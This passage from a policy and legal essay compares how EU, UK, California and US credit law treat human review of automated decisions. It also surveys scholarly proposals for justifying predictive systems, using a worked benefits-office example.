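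Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how that position would affect the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. This fits EDRi's account, although a news summary could have left out a smaller amendment.

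Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. According to White, negotiations between the institutions can start once Parliament has settled its position. Until they adopt a new text, the existing Article 22 and the rulings on it remain the law.

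### Britain: permission first, safeguards afterwards

Britain made a change of this sort on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban with a general permission. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

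This changes why a bank would add a reviewer. A German bank may need one for a decision to be lawful at all, while a British bank usually needs one only to avoid the safeguards. As a side effect, a British applicant whose case receives a proper review still has no claim to these four safeguards.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft still requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. Under the ICO's older, more specific guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh up and interpret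 the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and not routinely follow the system.

The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, so the final wording may differ. The accompanying impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The regulator found much the same in recruitment. It spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and reported on 31 March. Keystone Law (2026) quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, and adds that employers don't realise this. An employer who thinks of the hiring manager as the decision-maker may forget the hundreds of applicants whom the software rejected, with no human involved, before the manager saw a shortlist.

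The draft's treatment of "significant" decisions is relevant to DWP's advances model. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains that the same decision, such as a bank automatically freezing an account, may be significant for some people and not for others. The ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people for whom the decision is significant. DWP's staff decide whether to pay a flagged advance, but the model alone determines whose request has to wait. A day's delay is trivial for a claimant with savings but may be significant for one with no money for food. If delaying a request is a significant decision, an employee's later review of the payment doesn't make that decision any less automated.

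The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules already set by a human, such as accepting some types of payment card and declining others. This exclusion is sensible for payment cards, but if applied more broadly, it might cover something like Cigna's list of approved codes. Patients whose records nobody had read would then have none of these safeguards.

### California asks whether the reviewer can read the output

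California's privacy regulations contain the most direct answer to what a reviewer must understand. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. For a decision to count as involving a human, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision.
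2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

The Cigna doctors probably meet the first condition, since they are likely to have known what a mismatch of codes meant. They would fail the second if they signed refusals without opening the files. Herbert meets the second condition because he analyses plenty of other information about April, but it is doubtful whether he meets the first, which requires him to know how to interpret the ranking. He meets it if he only has to know that first place is better than eleventh. He and many real managers would probably fail it if they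 had to be able to tell when the ranking is unreliable.

California's rules have the same side effect as Europe's. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't require the business to give people notice of the technology, a way to opt out or an account of its logic. A business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. That option seems better for April than a review that happens before she has heard anything, because on appeal April can tell the reviewer what the system left out.

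### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can request these, whether or not a human was involved in the decision. This duty is in the statute, so it does not depend on a regulator's current guidance.

Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal just by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. If it refused because of a score, the reasons it gives must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and it may not leave out any principal one. Babic and Cohen wanted lenders to have to give the real reason rather than a merely respectable one, while Hadfield thought this requirement unnecessary.

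A reviewer changes where the reasons come from, but doesn't remove the duty to give them. The official commentary on Regulation B distinguishes several situations:

| What happened | Where the stated reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score led to the refusal | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage, but an employee then refused the loan | The factors the employee considered |
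| The score was borderline, and an employee then refused the loan | Both |

In the borderline case, the lender must know what influenced both the score and its employee. If the employee looked at the score and "had a bad feeling," the lender would have no letter it could lawfully send. The rule can therefore improve the review, because the lender needs its employees to record reasons it can put in the letter.

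According to the commentary, the duty doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which is the question that has troubled reviewers all along. The lender must disclose the actual factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that used the melon rule could comply by writing "usual breakfast: melon".

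The reviewer of that application could also meet California's three conditions. They know what the output means, they have looked at the applicant's receipts, income and debts, and they can approve the loan. A European reviewer would likewise have authority, competence in lending and all the relevant data. None of these tests requires the reviewer to find out why melon eaters default. If eating melon is a proxy for race or nationality, discrimination law may forbid the rule, but detecting this would require comparing many applicants, and a reviewer sees them one at a time.

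## Justifying the system as well as the single decision

The people who built the melon rule could have compared many applicants before the lender refused anyone. They also knew things no loan file contains, such as which other foods they had tested and why they chose to predict default. Several scholars therefore want the people who build and adopt a system to answer questions before any case reaches a reviewer.

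### What the finished model doesn't show

Selbst and Barocas want developers to record the choices behind a model. Suppose three lenders each commission a credit score. The first wants as few defaults as possible, so it will train its model to predict default. The second wants as much profit as possible, so it will train its model to predict profit per applicant. The third wants to reach people whom other lenders overlook, so it may have to pay for unusual data about people who have never borrowed. A customer who often pays late but always pays in the end could look risky to the first lender but excellent to the second, because of the late fees.

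The record would cover the target, the data, the facts the developers considered, the tests they ran and the options they rejected, with their reasons. It would also describe how the organisation uses the score. For example, one lender may automatically refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while a credit union may ask a loan officer to review anyone between 40% and 60%.

How a model is used sometimes matters more than the model itself. Selbst and Barocas mention that Chicago sought funding to predict which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city said it would offer them more social services, but it only put them under surveillance. Someone who examined only the predictions would have missed this change in use.

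A record can also supply a good reason for using a pattern that nobody understands. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and disadvantages black applicants. Some of them sue, and the lender has to show a business need for the data. Its engineer can't say what social media has to do with debt, only that the data show a link. But the records might show that the team built the model both with and without the social media data, and that the racial gap was smaller when the data were included. A court that insisted on an intuitive link would not consider this evidence, and its ruling could widen the gap.

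The same defence could in principle justify the melon rule, because the lender would have a reason to prefer it to the actual alternatives. Other entries in the record would be harder to judge. For example, if the team rejected a more sensible fact because it cost too much to collect, somebody has to decide how much the lender should have been willing to spend. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models can't be evaluated through either intuition or documentation.

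Somebody also has to read the records. One option is a public impact statement like those that American agencies write about the environment. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, and publishes a final version that discusses the alternatives, including doing nothing. Companies may not want to reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas also consider private records that a regulator or court could demand. Private records may not help a refused applicant unless somebody investigates or sues.

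### Approval before the first case

Green would not let a government agency use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions until the algorithm had passed two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. Green would rule out a few uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough, given how serious a mistake would be. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair, and outsiders can inspect its code, data and development.

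| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, choosing which claims to open needs little discretion, so a well-tested model could do most of it, but deciding whether to believe the courier about the fuel needs much more discretion.

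Because reviewers often fail to catch an algorithm's mistakes, the agency must also show that its own reviewers can catch them. Green suggests running quick experiments before the agency adopts the system, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The benefits office could mix 100 old claims with known answers into its caseworkers' queues and count how many wrong and right flags the caseworkers clear. Afterwards it would keep monitoring them, for example to see whether they override the model more often for one racial group than for another.

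In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to describe any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then accepts or rejects the proposal.

One purpose of requiring a justification for the system is to shift blame from the people who use it to the officials who adopt it. After facial recognition led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's proposal, the chief would have had to defend that error rate before anyone used the system.

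Public approval is a weaker safeguard for groups with few voters. DWP's model delayed foreign nationals more often than British ones, and many foreign nationals can't vote in British general elections. A council or parliament could read an honest report about such a model and approve it anyway, so the people it burdens would still need discrimination law.

Green's default is also somewhat questionable. If the evidence is poor, people go on deciding without the algorithm, but perhaps nobody has tested how well they decide. A fair report would compare the proposed system with the office's current practice, including the mistakes the office already makes.

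### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to a wider class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then base decisions about them on the predictions. They argue that these systems tend to fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, for reasons that a redesign can't easily remove.

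The recorded outcome is often not the one that matters. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested. People's futures are also hard to predict, and the population changes after the training data are collected. A proper way to contest decisions takes staff and time, which offsets some of the system's savings. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of critics having to show that it is.

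This case is strongest against predictions of conduct far in the future, such as whether someone will offend again. It is weaker against the benefits office, because the courier's claim either already contains an error or doesn't, and a caseworker can check. Abolishing a model doesn't always end prediction, since a bail judge without an algorithm still has to guess what the defendant will do.

Sometimes, though, an organisation can stop predicting. The benefits office could choose claims at random, which would spread the burden equally and spare people with irregular hours from repeated checks. But only 5% of claims contain errors, so the office would have to check about 6,000 claims to find the 300 errors that the model finds in 1,000 claims. Wang and colleagues' argument is a reason to make that comparison openly, but it doesn't show that random checks would be better.

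### What officials owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that a government would not be legitimate if it prevented its citizens from finding out whether it followed its own rules, even if it used its power for good ends. Power over other people has to stay within rules, and the people who exercise it need the community's authorisation. Authorisation resembles consent, and consent is doubtful if people don't know what they are consenting to.

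In one of Lazar's examples, a town lets a computer appoint 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of its choices. A constable orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish but can't prove they were appointed. Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by any reason to obey.

On this view, officials owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, but also to the people subject to their decisions. They must be able to explain their decisions, or the system that produces them, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are using their power properly, though they don't have to explain every decision as they make it. Lazar allows some secrecy, because officials can explain a sensitive system to the public's representatives. DWP withholds the design of its advances model, but could explain it to a parliamentary committee in private.

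Lazar also argues that an accurate but unexplained system is harder to justify than an effective but unexplained drug. Researchers can test a drug in trials, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same result they do. An office under pressure to save money may not want what the claimant wants, and few such offices have run a trial.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, distinguishes five things that officials might justify: the decision about one person, the rule behind it, the goal the system pursues, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and its effects across society. Explanation tools mostly address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three and give reasons that the public can understand, that appeal to political values, and that cover the whole distribution of benefits and burdens.

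In March 2025, for example, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identified. Telling students that deleting a certain phrase would have saved their visas would mainly teach them to keep quiet. A list of the phrases that counted most might suggest bias but could not settle whether the system was biased. Pamuk would ask officials how they had defined support for terrorism, whose posts they had used to train the system, and how they weighed a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser.

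Pamuk's main evidence that such reasons can help comes from Britain in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from taking their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The government assigned grades with a formula based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were hurt most. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. According to Pamuk, this explanation let people trace the unfair pattern to particular choices and hold the officials responsible. After protests, the government gave students the grades their teachers had predicted wherever those were higher than the formula's.

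The case is less encouraging for benefit claimants. A whole year group got its results on the same morning and could compare them, while the office flags claimants separately and they may never meet. The formula was also written by people, as Pamuk points out. With a learned model, officials could state their goal and publish the pattern of harm without being able to explain how the goal had led to the harm.

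Pamuk uses the same case against Lazar. Ministers had authorised the formula, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, yet the public rejected it. This counts against Lazar's procedural tests if they are meant to be sufficient. But Lazar separately requires that power serve justified ends, and could say that the formula did not.

Publishing more data doesn't necessarily lead to public debate. Allegheny County released extensive information about its child-welfare tool and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk thinks the county's officials should also have explained their aims and compromises in a forum accessible to the affected families. This would not settle the statistical dispute, but families could challenge the aims without first understanding the statistics.

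### A sound policy and a wrong refusal

Suppose the benefits office has done all this and a caseworker wrongly refuses the courier's claim. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and will not say why. The official discloses only who made the appointment, which laws authorized it, and what precautions exist against bias. This may be true and reassuring, but it gives the claimant no reason for the refusal. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think that information about an algorithm's design likewise fails to explain the individual decision, and that people who can reason for themselves are entitled to know why the state used its power against them in particular.

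Their argument concerns neutral information, such as the training data and the type of model. Selbst and Barocas, like Pamuk, also want to know the purposes behind a system, which would tell the courier more. But even the best account of why the office checks people with irregular hours would not explain the £400 difference on this claim.

A defender of the office could reply that a good record is itself a reason to follow the model. Officials do sometimes act on such indirect reasons, for example when the facts don't settle a case and they have to decide quickly. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that no better reason exists in those cases, whereas a model's prediction depends on something in the courier's claim, and nobody can tell the courier what it is. They accept that accuracy and speed may outweigh the lack of an explanation, but they still count it as a drawback.

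A short delay does little harm, so the policy may be enough to justify it even if the courier's claim turns out to be correct. If the office wrongly refuses the claim, a good policy may excuse the caseworker, but the office still owes the courier the money.

### Giving people something to question

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020) proposes that professionals should be able to contest a system's results while they use it, without waiting for a separate appeal. It draws on the work of Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning system for psychotherapists. Hirsch's team recommends introducing a system in phases with expert users and letting users trace each prediction to its basis, ask questions, and record disagreements.

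In the benefits office, a caseworker could click on the courier's flag, see that it depended partly on the box for weekly pay, and write that the form doesn't allow for pay that varies. After 50 such notes, somebody might redesign the form.

The chapter describes contestable design as a research agenda rather than a set of proven techniques. Letting a model learn from its users is also risky, because most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made its decisions worse. The office should therefore check the caseworkers' corrections against documents before it retrains the model on them.

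The courier has no screen to click on. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional and neglecting whether the person affected can "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Advice on how to get a better result doesn't fully solve this because it takes the system's goal as fixed. Ji wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and to give people chances to revisit decisions. The paper is a philosophical argument, mainly about life choices such as careers, and offers no evidence that these measures work. For the courier, a modest version would be a letter mentioning the £400 and inviting a reply before the office decides.

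### Dividing the work in the benefits office

The office could divide the four questions about a score as follows:

| Question | Designer | Agency | Caseworker | Appeal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the model reach this score? | Records the inputs, tests and rejected options | Refuses to buy a model without these records | Checks that the courier's data are correct | Can demand the records |
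| Why does the pattern hold in the world? | Says how the old records came about and which patterns nobody can explain | Investigates likely causes | Reports problems such as the pay box | Sends repeated faults back to the agency |
| Does the pattern fit this person? | Lists the kinds of claim the model handles badly | Gives caseworkers time and authority | Hears the courier and decides from the documents | Looks at the documents afresh |
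| Is it a permissible ground? | Compares models with and without the disputed fact | Chooses between them and defends the choice in public | Doesn't treat the score as proof of an error | Decides whether the choice was lawful |

No caseworker could discover from the courier's file why irregular hours go with errors, but the agency could find out by running an experiment. It would give half of the claimants with irregular hours, chosen at random, a form with a separate box for each week's pay, and inspectors would check both halves equally thoroughly. If they found errors in 10% of claims on the old form and 4% on the new one, the old form would be causing most of the errors. The agency should then replace it and retrain the model.

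Suppose the designer has also built a model that ignores working hours. Both versions flag 1,000 claims:

| | Faulty claims | Sound claims, irregular hours | Sound claims, regular hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses working hours | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Model that ignores them | 280 | 250 | 470 |

If the office uses working hours, it finds 20 more faulty claims and checks 170 fewer honest people with regular hours, but 150 more with irregular hours. The designer can supply these numbers, but the agency has to decide whether the exchange is fair and state its decision publicly. The agency also has to check some of the claims that the model didn't flag. If staff check 450 of these at random, they should find about ten of the errors that the model missed.

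The caseworker then only has to find out whether the £400 difference is an error. If the caseworker gets it wrong, the appeal body can correct the decision. But if the appeal body can deal only with single cases, the next courier will fill in the same form and have to appeal too, so it also needs the power to make the agency respond to the fault. Even then, the agency will learn little from appeals about the 700 people whom the model wrongly flags. They have hardly anything to appeal against once the office has paid them, so the agency has to count their delays itself.
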